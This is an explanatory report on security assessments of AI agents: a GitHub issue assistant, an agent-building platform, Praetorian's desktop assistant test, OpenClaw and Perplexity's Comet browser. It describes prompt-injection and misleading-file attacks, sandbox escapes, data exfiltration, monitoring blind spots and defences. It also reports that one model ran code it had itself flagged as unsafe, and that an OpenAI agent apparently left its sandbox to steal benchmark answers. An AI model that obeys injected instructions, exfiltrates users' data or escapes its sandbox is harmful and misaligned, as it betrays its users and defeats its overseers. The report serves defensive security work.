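The terminal tool ran in a container, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Nothing blocked the container's outgoing traffic, so the assessors opened a connection from it to a server outside the company and used that connection to control the container remotely.

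They then found that the container could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of the repositories that customers had enrolled in the service. An attack that began with an issue on one repository could therefore expose code from other repositories. The assistant was a confused deputy because it used the service's storage access on a stranger's behalf.

A malicious repository owner could achieve the same result more easily by putting a script in the repository and having the assistant run it while working on an issue.

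### Consent by tagging

After the test, the assessors asked the developers what protections they had relied on. For user approval, the developers considered anyone who tags an issue to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent".

There is a reasonable case for this position. Outsiders can't apply tags, so the assistant does nothing until someone the project already trusts with its code has looked at the issue. GitHub Security Lab describes a similar arrangement for automated builds, in which a "safe to test" label shows that someone with write privileges has vetted an outsider's change. GitHub's own issue agent also starts work only for users with write access. Asking the owner to approve every file the assistant opens would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. When a repository is the target, a developer still has to merge the patch, so the tag isn't the only safeguard.

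In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), Przymus, Happe and Cito had an experienced developer and a security specialist read 51 malicious bug reports that a model had generated. The reports looked plausible at first glance, but the reviewers judged that a person reading closely could stop most of them.

Eykholt and colleagues reply that the developers' position assumes users understand what the agent might do and can recognise malicious behaviour. An owner can't recognise hostile text they can't see, so the assessors conclude that this kind of approval isn't a reliable security boundary.

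That answer is correct, but the position would fail even if owners read all of the raw text. An owner can accept a risk to their own repository, but not on behalf of the company that runs the platform or the other customers whose code it stores. The threat model also includes malicious owners, and requiring their consent protects nobody because they would consent to their own attacks.

Another problem is that the owner tags an issue before the model has written its commands, so the owner can review only a description of the bug. A reviewer who applies a "safe to test" label can read the code that is about to run, but GitHub Security Lab still recommended the label only as a temporary fix, because an attacker might change the code between the approval and the run, and because reviewers make mistakes.

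GitHub has since moved towards limits that don't depend on the maintainer's judgement. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* covers a setting that lets outsiders' pull requests start automated jobs with access to a project's secrets. A default policy blocks the setting in public repositories that have no policy of their own, and GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date to enforce this on repositories that already used it. Owners can still choose to allow the setting.

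When someone assigns GitHub's own coding agent to an issue, GitHub asks whether the directive came from that person or from the person who filed the issue. The developers of the tested assistant in effect treated everything as coming from the person who tagged it. It would be more accurate to say that this person authorises work on the issue, but that its text still comes from a stranger. On that view, a tag could justify reading one repository and posting a comment, but not running arbitrary programs on a shared platform.

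### Why monitoring stayed silent

The logging and monitoring in the company's cloud infrastructure did not flag the attack. The infrastructure had previously hosted ordinary applications, and the developers assumed that these tools would be good enough for the issue assistant.

An ordinary application offers a fixed set of functions, and someone abusing it usually connects from outside. The monitoring treated external addresses as suspicious and internal services as trusted. In this attack, only an issue came from outside, and it arrived like any other. The commands then came from the assistant, a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control.

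The system also didn't always log the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. Conventional logs would show that a program had run in the container, but investigators might have struggled to connect it to a particular GitHub issue. The assessors add that such systems seldom block an action before it happens, because doing so would slow the agent down.

A useful alarm would respond to what the agent does, regardless of where the request came from. An assistant that reads code and writes comments does not need to connect to an unknown server, so a single such connection should have triggered an alert.

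### How often misleading bug reports work

Eykholt and colleagues report what the assessors achieved but not how many attempts it took. The missing success rate matters fairly little for the attack on the platform, since one success is enough and the attacker can practise elsewhere. It matters more for the attack on repositories, because each attempt needs an owner to tag an issue and a reviewer to accept the patch. The findings also come from a single product running on open models from 2025, so it is unclear whether a better model would have refused.

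Przymus and colleagues gave their 51 reports to SWE-agent, a similar open-source repair agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent produced a patch that served the attacker's purpose for 46 of them (90%). Of the 38 reports meant to create a security problem, 33 succeeded. The other 13 were meant only to waste computing time or reviewers' attention.

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to write 750 misleading issue descriptions based on 150 real repair tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the patch passed the project's tests and contained the planted weakness. On GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R, the success rate was between 48.5% and 54.0%. These rates somewhat overstate what a typical attacker would achieve, because the researchers kept only descriptions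 that had already led an agent running on a fourth model to insert the weakness.

The researchers then tried Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 cases that had fooled all three models. It produced a working but compromised patch in 85.4% of them, so a stronger model was not a reliable defence in these cases. The researchers suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely, but this test can't establish that because Opus 4.5 was tested only on cases that had already fooled the other models.

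So the assistant's open models probably don't explain the IBM result. Models released since then resist prompt injection better, but misleading bug reports may still be difficult for them because the agent is supposed to act on such reports, and a harmful request can look like an ordinary part of that work. Trad and colleagues examined 600 attacks that their model-based detectors had missed. The most common reason, in 359 cases, was that the detector had treated the harmful part as a normal bug fix or feature request.

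Screening the reports in advance helps only somewhat. Trad and colleagues told models what to look for, and the models classified 62.3% of issues correctly on average. The best single filter that Przymus and colleagues tried caught 24 of the 51 malicious reports and raised three false alarms on 100 genuine issues from one project. At those rates, if one report in a thousand were malicious, the filter would raise more than 60 false alarms for each attack it caught, and maintainers would soon stop paying attention to them.

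Checks on the finished patch had similar gaps. In the study by Przymus and colleagues, 35 of the 51 patches caused no new test failures, and CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of weakness, flagged none. GitHub Copilot's automated review made a security-related comment on 30 of the 51, or 58%, but only one of those comments was among the high-confidence ones, and a reviewer had to open some of the others to see them. The researchers conclude that people must stay involved and read even the low-confidence comments.

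### The recommended controls

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, finer access control for tools, input and output sanitization, and better logging. They don't report a retest or say what the developers changed, so the effect of each control on this product can only be inferred. The table lists the part of the attack that each control would probably have stopped.

| Control | Link it would have broken | What could still happen |
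|---|---|---|
| Remove hidden text and likely injections from issues | Hidden instructions reaching the model | A visible, plausible lie misleads the model |
| Decide each tool request by user, repository, tool and data | An outsider's issue leading to a terminal command | The model gives bad advice after only reading files |
| Restrict the files and system functions available to running code | A permitted command starting other programs | The agent misuses what its task still requires |
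| Block outgoing connections except to listed addresses | Remote control of the container from outside | Data leaves in a public issue comment |
| Use a low-privilege account limited to the current repository | Access to stored copies of other repositories | The current repository's contents leak |
| Check outputs for credentials and private code | Secrets appearing in a comment or patch | A patch contains a weakness but no secrets |
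| Log the agent's reasoning, actions and results | The attack going unnoticed | The damage happens before anyone responds |

The assessors consider role-based access control, which grants rights according to a person's job, too coarse for agents, because the assistant can act under the same role whether it is following an owner or a stranger's hidden text. They suggest considering the circumstances of each request instead, such as whose repository it concerns and how sensitive the data is. They also want operating-system limits that would hold even after the model followed a malicious instruction.

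Most developers aren't experts in any of this. Eykholt and colleagues object to the habit of leaving security to vague prompt instructions or to users who can't judge the risks, and the argument from tagging is a good example. They ask researchers to provide hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call from the application.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) shows that a product can combine most of these controls. It describes Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents automatically on repositories. The designers assumed that an agent would try to read, change and send things it shouldn't. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall, and separate containers hold the credentials for the model and the outside tools. The agent can't write to GitHub directly. The system holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished, then checks them against fixed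 limits on their type and number and removes secrets. It keeps logs at the firewall, the model connection and the tools, so an outgoing connection like the one in the IBM test would leave a record outside the agent's container. GitHub published no attack results with the design, so it is evidence that the controls are practical, but not that they withstand attacks.

Most of these controls protect the platform but do much less to stop a bad patch, which an agent can write without leaving its sandbox. GitHub withholds comments by people without write access from its issue agent's model, but an outsider's issue can still reach the model once a maintainer assigns it to the agent. The agent can therefore only propose a draft, which a person has to review and merge, and the user who asked for the change can't approve it.

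## Two agents with tools that run code

The issue assistant's developers used a command filter to stop a stranger's text from starting programs, but it failed. Other agents run code by design, because their users want data analysed, files converted or small programs tested. Assessors already know that such an agent can run code, so they have to establish who can choose the code and what it can reach once it runs. IBM Research and the security firm Praetorian have each published a test of this kind of product.

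### An agent-building platform

The second product Eykholt and colleagues tested in 2025, a feature of a larger AI service, let people build chatbot agents. It added a library of ready-made tools to an existing page for trying out chat models. Users could assemble an agent, test it, publish it to their workspace and open it to others through a randomly generated public address.

The assessors considered one main attacker, a user of the platform who was allowed to design agents and give them tools. Such a user could easily publish an agent built to do harm, but the assessors ruled this out of scope because it would reveal no flaw in the platform. Similarly, when a customer of a web hosting company puts up a fraudulent page, the company takes the page down because its servers have no flaw to repair.

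The remaining scope was whether the platform gave users more access than intended, so the assessors looked for ways to gain higher privileges, escape the sandbox or reach sensitive system resources that no agent should need.

This was a reasonable boundary, but the assessors don't report testing an important case, in which a stranger chats with another person's published agent. If that agent had a tool that ran code, the stranger might have reached the same machines through prompt injection, even without an account on the platform.

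### Code that ran with or without the model

The assessors worried most about two of the tools. One was an interpreter that ran Python code written by the model. The other was a tool builder, in which users described a new tool's inputs and supplied its Python code. Both ran code on the service's infrastructure with few restrictions, and the assessors could use either to issue commands to the operating system.

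The assessors asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the environment. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it anyway. Nothing in the platform triggered a refusal or a request for approval in response to that warning.

The tool builder had a debug interface where users could call their own tools with any inputs, and the code ran without going through the model. A model that refused every dangerous request would not have stopped users from running dangerous code this way.

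Debug interfaces are normal, since developers want to check that a tool works before a model calls it. Removing this one would have inconvenienced honest users and left the interpreter unchanged. The better fix is to limit what the code can reach, however it is started.

The platform had few restrictions because its developers thought of it as a playground and assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Users could have checked the inputs to their own tools, but the weaknesses the assessors found next were in the service's own environment, and customers presumably can't change the network rules on the provider's servers.

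### What the container left open

The code ran in a container. Programs in different containers normally share one operating-system kernel, so how well a container separates them depends on its settings. This container placed no limits on outgoing connections, barely filtered programs' requests to the kernel, and had access to sensitive resources on the host machine.

It also held material that the user's code didn't need, including SSL root certificates, the addresses of internal services and information about internal systems. Eykholt and colleagues don't report finding a password there. They are concerned that an attacker could use such material to gain further privileges or move to other systems.

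Data also persisted from one container instance to the next, even when the assessors returned later. A user could therefore find files from another user's earlier session without trying to deceive the model, which would be horizontal privilege escalation. The assessors present this as a risk and don't report reading a real customer's files.

Limits on accounts, system functions and outgoing connections would address most of these faults, just as they would have contained the issue assistant. For the rest, the assessors advise developers to put as little as possible in the image from which each container starts, and to remove sensitive material before anyone's code runs in the container. They disclosed the findings promptly and gave the responsible teams technical details for the repairs, but they report no retest.

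### A desktop assistant for asset management

Praetorian's *Which Came First* describes an engagement in which the client relied much more on the model. The product was a desktop application that connected Claude Opus 4.5 to another company's asset-management platform. Instead of clicking through dashboards, users could ask the agent how many tickets were open or tell it to update a record.

Praetorian published the account in late March 2026. Security Boulevard, which republishes the firm's posts, lists it as the next post after one it dates to 24 March, and Aviatrix, a network security vendor, places the test in March.

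The client was confident in its controls. The agent ran in a sandbox, and the developers had written strict system prompts and repeated instructions before each message. They had also added hooks to prevent accidental disclosure. Hooks are ordinary code that runs at fixed points regardless of the model's output.

Praetorian says that these controls held up and that it found another way in. The hooks guarded against disclosure, but the client relied largely on the model to decide whether a particular file was safe to run.

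### Testing one model with another

Typing prompts by hand is slow, and a tester soon loses track of what worked, so the assessors wrote a script that could operate the application. Another instance of Claude used the script to exchange messages with the agent hundreds of times. The attacking model followed the methodology of Augustus, Praetorian's open-source testing tool. The version described in pkg.go.dev's *Augustus* (2026) has more than 210 attacks and works with 28 model providers. Because the script operated the real application, the exchanges tested the agent together with its tools and instructions, rather than the model alone.

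After a couple of hours, the assessors could see patterns in the agent's behavior. It refused most dangerous requests and wouldn't even list the files in one folder, but it readily wrote and ran very simple test programs. It was also less careful about changing existing files than about creating new ones. The second model was most useful for finding these inconsistencies. The assessors then designed the successful attack themselves, using what the automated exchanges had shown them.

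Multi-turn attacks matter more as models improve. Praetorian says on its blog that most production models now refuse the familiar single-message attacks, so it extended Augustus to carry them out over several turns. Praetorian has a reason to praise automated testing because it sells it, but an independent experiment also found large gains from giving testers a model.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 people mainly by their experience of penetration testing. Each person spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other had no language model. The assisted testers made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for the others. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers reached the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 others.

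The assisted testers were much worse at staying in scope. Fifteen of the 20 attacked or scanned something outside the authorised scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 who worked alone. The assisted group took 505 such actions and the other group took eight. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but 11 of the other 16 assisted testers also went out of scope.

The same model working alone made 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but it never got into the internal network and went out of scope 73 times. The unassisted group made 16 findings that nobody in the assisted group made, 11 of them rated high or critical. A customer who replaced people with a model based on the number of findings could therefore miss some of the most serious ones.

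This experiment targeted an ordinary network, so the figures don't carry over directly to tests of language-model applications. In Praetorian's setup, the attacking model worked through one application, which probably made it less likely to accidentally reach someone else's server. But the agent it talked to could update records, so a careless request could have changed real data. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, mentions automated testers that modify or delete test accounts and generate thousands of emails.

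Practitioners seem to know they have to check a model's work. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the previous year. About three quarters of those users said they checked a model's output substantially before acting on it. Of all respondents, 85% would keep a person involved even if a model could do all the technical work, most often to control risk and keep the test within safe limits. One respondent said that a model may lose track of those limits when the software compresses a long conversation.

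### The attempts that failed and the one that worked

Even after the assessors knew the agent's habits, Opus 4.5 repeatedly blocked their attempts to run their own code. When they disguised hostile code, the model refused to run it, either after decoding it or because it couldn't confirm that the code was safe. When they tried to have code run indirectly, the model inspected each file first. They also tried to build trust with a harmless file and then replace it, but the model read the file again before every run.

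The model refused to run anything it couldn't interpret or judged to be dangerous. This is about as good a policy as a model could have, but it fails when the model misinterprets a file. The assessors eventually misled the model about what one file would do, the model ran it, and they gained control of the sandbox.

Praetorian attributes the mistake to a general weakness of language models, which often rely on the information surrounding a file when the file itself is too difficult to inspect directly. In this case, the assessors had supplied both the file and the surrounding information.

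The sandbox contained the application's entire business logic. The assessors could read the system prompts, the definitions of the agent's tools, the file the developers used to build the environment, and the server program that ran all the integrations. The hooks guarded the agent's replies, but much of what the client wanted to protect was in these files. Praetorian doesn't list passwords or access tokens among the files' contents, and it says it neither accessed nor removed customer data. An attacker could still have used the prompts and tool definitions to plan a more serious attack.

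### The repairs

Praetorian's main recommendation was to have the operating system restrict what could run. The sandbox should not let the agent make an uploaded file executable or run any program that the developers hadn't installed in advance. An uploaded file then wouldn't run even if the model misjudged it.

The application should also check what an uploaded file contains, and the check should still apply after someone renames the file. This would probably have stopped the attack earlier, but it is better as a second barrier because it depends on recognising unwanted file types. Praetorian also recommended guardrails for dangerous operations in the tools themselves.

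The last recommendation was to limit outgoing connections. The sandbox needed to reach only a couple of outside services but could connect to the whole internet. Praetorian doesn't consider a firewall the primary control, because hostile code is already running by the time the firewall acts, but a firewall can make that code much less useful to an attacker.

All of these repairs leave the business logic in the sandbox. Eykholt and colleagues' advice to remove sensitive material from the environment applies here too. If the developers ran the integration server elsewhere and gave the agent only a narrow interface to it, someone who took over the sandbox would find little to read. GitHub Agentic Workflows separates agents from credentials in a similar way.

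Praetorian says the client has since fixed the vulnerability, but doesn't specify which recommendations the client adopted or describe a retest. Just telling the model to be more suspicious of uploaded files would be a much weaker fix than making the operating system refuse to run them.

### What a refusal is worth

Opus 4.5's refusals stopped several competent attempts and forced professional assessors to prepare an attack specifically for this agent. A less skilled or less patient attacker might have given up. The model also recognized disguised code, which the issue assistant's pattern-matching filter was not built to do. Each refusal is a chance to catch the attacker if the application records it and someone looks at the record.

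On the agent-building platform, the model's caution gave almost no protection, because the model ran code it had flagged and the debug interface bypassed the model entirely. A more cautious model would have helped with the interpreter but not with the tool builder.

Even a model that nearly always refuses is a poor main barrier when another model can make hundreds of attempts cheaply and the attacker learns from each refusal, as Praetorian's assessors did. They needed only one success to read everything in the sandbox.

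The attacker also supplies much of the evidence on which the model bases its decision. A filter for prompt injection might not help, since the files can be deceptive even when the request is worded harmlessly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a related attack in August. After a reader pointed out that the model in that case never followed a malicious instruction, Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment" attack.

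A model also refuses only the requests it recognises as forbidden. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a red-team exercise by the security firm Quarkslab against a customer's support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt. But when the request took a different form, it disclosed its tool calls, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its safety classifier. The rule in the system prompt covered what people asked, and nothing checked what the assistant sent back. El Yadini concludes that only filtering the output fixes the problem reliably.

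Newer models will probably refuse more harmful instructions, as Opus 5's improved results on prompt injection suggest, but they might also refuse more legitimate ones. A model that declined to run any file it couldn't fully inspect would have resisted Praetorian's attack, but it would also reject many legitimate programs, and customers would press the developers to relax it. An operating system that runs only preinstalled programs can block all others without assessing whether each one is safe.

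Google Cloud recommends two layers of control. Every action must first pass fixed policy rules, and models then check for hostile prompts or sensitive data. The models can catch attacks that the rules don't cover, but a model's mistake can't by itself authorise an action that the rules forbid.

The later stages of an attack need their own controls. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection is only the first step of a longer attack. A research paper of the same name calls for defences well beyond those aimed at injection. In both of these engagements, a firewall could have interrupted the attack after the model had failed.

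### Sandboxes fail too

Calling an environment a "sandbox" does not ensure that it limits the harm a model can do. The sandbox at Praetorian's client contained the things most worth stealing, and the container on the agent-building platform could connect to any outside server.

Vendors' descriptions of isolation can also be wrong. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reported that Kinnaird McQuade of BeyondTrust had examined a code interpreter in Amazon's cloud. Amazon described one of its network modes as completely isolated, but the mode still let some traffic out, which McQuade used to control the environment remotely. Rubrik Zero Labs (2026) described a malicious document that led Microsoft Copilot to escape a network-isolated sandbox. PentesterLab discussed an OpenAI agent that left its sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal benchmark answers.

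Testing a sandbox is in one respect easier than testing a model's judgement, because the assessor can run a harmless program inside it and see directly whether the program can reach an outside server, a credential or files from a second test account's session. The sandbox's settings usually give the same result each time, so a few careful trials can replace hundreds of conversations. Customers should ask for this test even if the model refuses to run the assessor's program, because an attacker may later persuade it to run one.

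### OpenClaw in February 2026

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to see whether agents had become more secure since their 2025 tests. They chose it partly because companies often copy or adapt popular open-source agents for their own products. They analyzed its design and code as of February 2026 but did not run a penetration test on a live installation.

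The software engineer Peter Steinberger first released the assistant in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It was briefly called Moltbot in January, when 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that a hacker had shown how to compromise it through a backdoor. Millions of people still rushed to install it, according to a talk description in SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems.

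OpenClaw is an assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A central program, the gateway, collects the chat history and the list of permitted tools and passes them to a language model. When the model calls a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task finishes or fails. The tools can run commands and operate a web browser, so the assistant can do much of what its owner can.

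By February 2026 its developers had added many defences. New devices and people sending private messages had to complete a pairing step, and only people on an allowlist could talk to the assistant in group chats. Tools and sessions open to the public could run in containers. The project used VirusTotal to check skills, which are add-ons for the assistant, for malware. An automated audit checked for known configuration mistakes. The project also said it had used formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that software has a stated property, for several components, but it had withdrawn the repository with the details, so that defence is hard to credit.

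This design was better than those of the two products that IBM had tested in 2025. But the owner's main session still ran outside the sandbox by default, with the owner's privileges, and hostile text in a file, photo or web page could reach the model there. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the agent could then, in theory, edit its own configuration or code and switch off the defences. If the computer also let the owner do administrator tasks without a password, an attacker who hijacked the session could change users' passwords and keep control of the machine.

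They think this follows from letting an agent act as its user, and that no update could fix it. An allowlist that the agent can rewrite protects the owner only until someone misleads the agent. Nvidia's NemoClaw addresses part of the problem by running OpenClaw in a sandbox separate from the host machine, but *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent* (bdtechtalks) reports a successful prompt injection against it. Separating an agent from the host doesn't stop it from misusing whatever its owner has connected inside the sandbox.

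OpenClaw's permission rules are also a problem because owners can set them for the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated rules of precedence determine which setting applies. If each of those four levels could allow an action, forbid it or leave it unset, that action alone would have 81 possible combinations of settings.

An owner might forbid commands everywhere, later allow them for one agent to help with a programming project, and months later add that agent to a family group chat. Each decision is reasonable when the owner makes it. But whether a relative's message can now run a command depends on the order in which the software applies the rules, and the owner has probably forgotten that order or never knew it. Owners may also loosen a rule because it blocks something they want, without noticing what else it blocks.

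An automated audit can catch a setting that is nearly always dangerous, but every rule in this example is valid. Eykholt and colleagues observe that an audit can miss such errors because the fault is a mismatch between the policy and what the owner wanted. An assessor can find them by asking the owner who should be able to do what, then trying those actions from each person's account.

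## The Comet browser audit by Trail of Bits

People stay signed in to their mail, their bank and their employer's systems in one browser, so an assistant that can operate the browser can reach all of them. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has such an assistant in its sidebar. It can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the assistant before launch, and the firm tested it in April 2025. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, which the firm published in February 2026, describes five exploits. Each took a user's email out of Gmail after the user had asked only for a summary of a web page.

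### Two trust zones and the tools between them

The assessors began with a threat model, using TRAIL, the firm's own process. They divided Comet into two main trust zones. The first is the user's machine, which holds browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that show a website that the user has already signed in). The second is Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and the agent's sessions. Data moves between the two through the assistant's tools for fetching web addresses, controlling the browser and searching the history.

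An attacker who can influence those tools doesn't need the user's password, because the browser is already signed in and the mail site accepts its tool calls as requests from the user. The assessors used this map to decide which attacks to build, looking for ways a tool could take private data out of a signed-in session or act on the user's behalf.

The two zones show where data is, but not who wrote it. When a user opens a stranger's page, the page is on the user's machine, in the same zone as the user's cookies. Someone who relied on the diagram alone might trust the page as much as the rest of that zone. In its recommendations, Trail of Bits treats user input, system prompts and outside content as separate levels of trust.

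### From a summary to stolen mail

All five exploits followed the same general steps. The user opened a page that the attacker controlled and asked the assistant to summarise it. The page contained instructions that made the assistant open Gmail in the user's signed-in session, copy the email and send it to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits sorts the techniques into four categories: false summarisation instructions, fake security mechanisms, fake system instructions and fake user requests.

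The account mentions no step that required the user's approval. The last column of this table shows where such a step could have gone.

| Step | Permission it used | Possible approval step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the hostile page | Reading the open page | None that would help, since the user has just asked for this |
| It opens other pages | Fetching addresses and controlling the browser | Before it leaves the site the user asked about |
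| It reads the user's email | The signed-in Gmail session | Before it opens an account the request didn't mention |
| It passes the email to the attacker | Sending data to any web server | Before one site's data goes to another, showing the data and the destination |

The assistant needs only the first permission to summarize one page. The other three are excessive agency for that task, although the assistant may need them if a user asks it to answer an email or book a flight.

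Asking the user for approval before the assistant opens the mailbox would probably work best. That request would be rare during a summary, and the user could easily see that it made no sense. If the assistant asked before opening every new page, people would soon learn to approve without reading. If it asked only at the last step, when the data is about to be sent, the user would have to judge an unfamiliar address and a block of data, which is much harder. A rule that covered only sending email would have missed these exploits, because the data left in ordinary web requests.

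The approval also has to come from something a web page can't imitate, such as a button in the browser's own interface. In one exploit, a web page contained a fake user message authorising the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site. The assistant treated this message as the user's consent and relied on it when it encountered the next set of instructions. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, although no account gained new rights.

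The same-origin policy in browsers stops one site from reading another's data, so a script on a hostile page can't read the user's mail in another tab. The assistant gets around this because it reads both sites with the user's authority and carries the data across. It is a confused deputy, and the browser can't distinguish its visit to Gmail from one the user wanted. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) concludes that the traditional policy is not enough to prevent such transfers in browsers with agents.

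### A spelling correction that changed the result

The first version of one test text contained a few accidental spelling errors, and the assistant acted on it. When the assessors corrected the errors, the assistant identified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concludes that this exploit needed the errors to work, but doesn't explain why or say how many times it ran each version. Chance may explain some of the difference. If each version worked half the time and was run once, the first would succeed and the second fail in a quarter of such tests.

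An assessor can learn little from a single pass or fail in either case. If the spelling made the difference, an assessor who had proofread the text first would have recorded that the assistant resisted it, and the customer might have concluded that the assistant resisted that whole type of attack. If the difference was due to chance, another run could have reversed the result. The product, its permissions and the attacker's aim were the same throughout.

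This is a further reason to report success rates over many runs and varied texts. For the same reason, a finding should state what the assistant has permission to do, such as open the user's mailbox while summarising an unrelated page and send what it reads to any server. Developers can act on that finding directly, and it stays true until someone changes the permissions, whereas a finding that the assistant obeys a particular text can stop being true after a trivial edit or a model update.

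### The five recommendations

Trail of Bits addresses its recommendations to any company that builds AI into a product:

1. Map the trust boundaries and data flows from the start, using a threat model that covers how an AI system makes decisions and moves data.
2. Keep system instructions, user input and outside content separate, with different rules for each.
3. Test regularly and systematically for prompt injection, including attacks with several steps and attempts to escalate permissions.
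4. Give the agent only the permissions its main function needs, then audit what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, sanitise and monitor the AI system's input as developers would any other untrusted input.

The fourth recommendation would have helped most against these exploits, because an assistant without access to Gmail can't leak email from it, whatever instructions the page contains. But "main function" is hard to define for a browser assistant that Perplexity offers as a helper for almost anything. Limits for each task would fit better. A request for a summary could let the assistant read only one page, and the user would have to take a further step to grant access to the mailbox.

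The second recommendation is necessary, but developers can only partly carry it out. Software can label a web page as outside content before passing it to the model, and can apply different rules to actions that follow from the page, but it can't ensure that the model treats the page according to its label.

None of the five recommendations includes requiring a person's approval before a sensitive action. This omission is surprising because Comet's user is usually at the screen. The browser company Brave, which later found similar weaknesses in Comet, does recommend requiring approval.

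### Perplexity's response

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in Trail of Bits' account that the firm's approach helped to "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that its threat modelling now informs Perplexity's continuing tests. The account doesn't describe the repairs or report a retest.

Perplexity and Purdue University later published research on Perplexity's defences. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that outside content can look trustworthy once an internal service has fetched it. The system flags every tool that might return such content, including tools that read web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. Each time the agent uses a flagged tool, a detector scans the raw result. The detector ignores summaries written by a model, since hostile text may already have influenced them.

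The system splits long pages into pieces and scans them in parallel while the agent plans its next step. If the detector flags any piece, the system withholds the whole result and gives the agent a short notice instead. The notice leaves out the details of the attack so that they can't influence the agent or help the attacker improve the attack.

This is a practical version of Trail of Bits' second recommendation, because the software rather than the agent decides what is untrusted. The weak part is the detector. When Zhang and colleagues tuned it to flag about 1% of harmless pages, it caught 84.1% of the attacks in their test set and would have let the rest reach the agent.

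The detector's performance also depended on what it had seen in training. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.905 on the standard test. The score rose to 0.935 on websites left out of training, but fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and 0.788 when the hostile text was in a new kind of place on the page. The last result is the most worrying because attackers choose where to put their text. Zhang and colleagues also left images out of scope.

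TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing* reports that Perplexity describes the detector as one layer of defense, alongside tool permissions limited by default and user confirmation for sensitive actions. The other two layers matter more for an attack like Trail of Bits' because they could stop it after the detector has failed.

It is unclear how often Comet asked users to confirm its actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, reports that ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Comet "proceeds autonomously once initiated". The survey may have missed undocumented controls. It also found no third-party testing of Comet, because Trail of Bits had done its audit eight months earlier but hadn't yet published it. In an afternoon, an assessor could find out when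 Comet asks for confirmation by giving it a series of sensitive tasks in a test account.

### Whether the gaps were closed before launch

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, and made it free to everyone on 2 October. Brave reported its first finding on 25 July, 16 days after the first release.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a vulnerability that Brave found in Comet. The user asked Comet to summarise a discussion page where a stranger had left a comment containing hidden instructions. Following those instructions, the assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail, and posted both where the attacker could see them. The attacker could then take over the account without the user doing anything beyond asking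 for the summary.

There is little doubt that the weakness Brave reported was real, because Perplexity acknowledged it and began fixing it within two days. Brave did have an interest in finding fault, since it was building a competing assistant.

Brave's attack followed nearly the same steps as in the April audit. While summarizing an untrusted page, Comet opened the user's signed-in mail and then disclosed information. Brave's attack required less of the attacker, who only had to leave a comment on someone else's website. Chaikin and Sahib attribute the weakness to Comet's passing part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits had recommended separating the two.

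Polley's statement may still be true if "these gaps" means only the five exploits from April. Perplexity could have repaired Comet so that they no longer worked, and nothing Brave published shows that they still did. But a customer would probably take "these gaps" to mean a hostile page's ability to steal mail when a user asks for a summary, and Perplexity had not removed that ability by launch.

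Perplexity also had trouble fixing the vulnerability that Brave found. It made a first fix on 27 July, but Brave's retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability had been fixed. After publishing its finding on 20 August, Brave tested again and added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack. PPC Land quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the vulnerability was fixed.

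On 1 October, the day before Comet became free, Brave reported another route for prompt injection. Chaikin and Sahib found in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that when a user took a screenshot and asked about it, the assistant could follow text in the image that was almost invisible to a person. Defences that check a page's text could miss it. Brave's timeline, which ends with publication on 21 October, lists no fix.

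The security firm LayerX had reported a different problem in late August: a malicious link could expose email and calendar data. PPC Land says Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw no security impact. On 22 October, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", which is more accurate than saying an audit had closed the gaps.

### What a retest can establish

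Brave's retest on 28 July was valuable because it exposed an incomplete fix within a day. But passing a retest doesn't show that a new attack will fail, and Brave's later note shows how quickly a passing result can become outdated.

The difference matters less for SQL injection, because a parameterised query also stops hostile inputs that nobody has tried. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, argues that no known method blocks prompt injections as a class.

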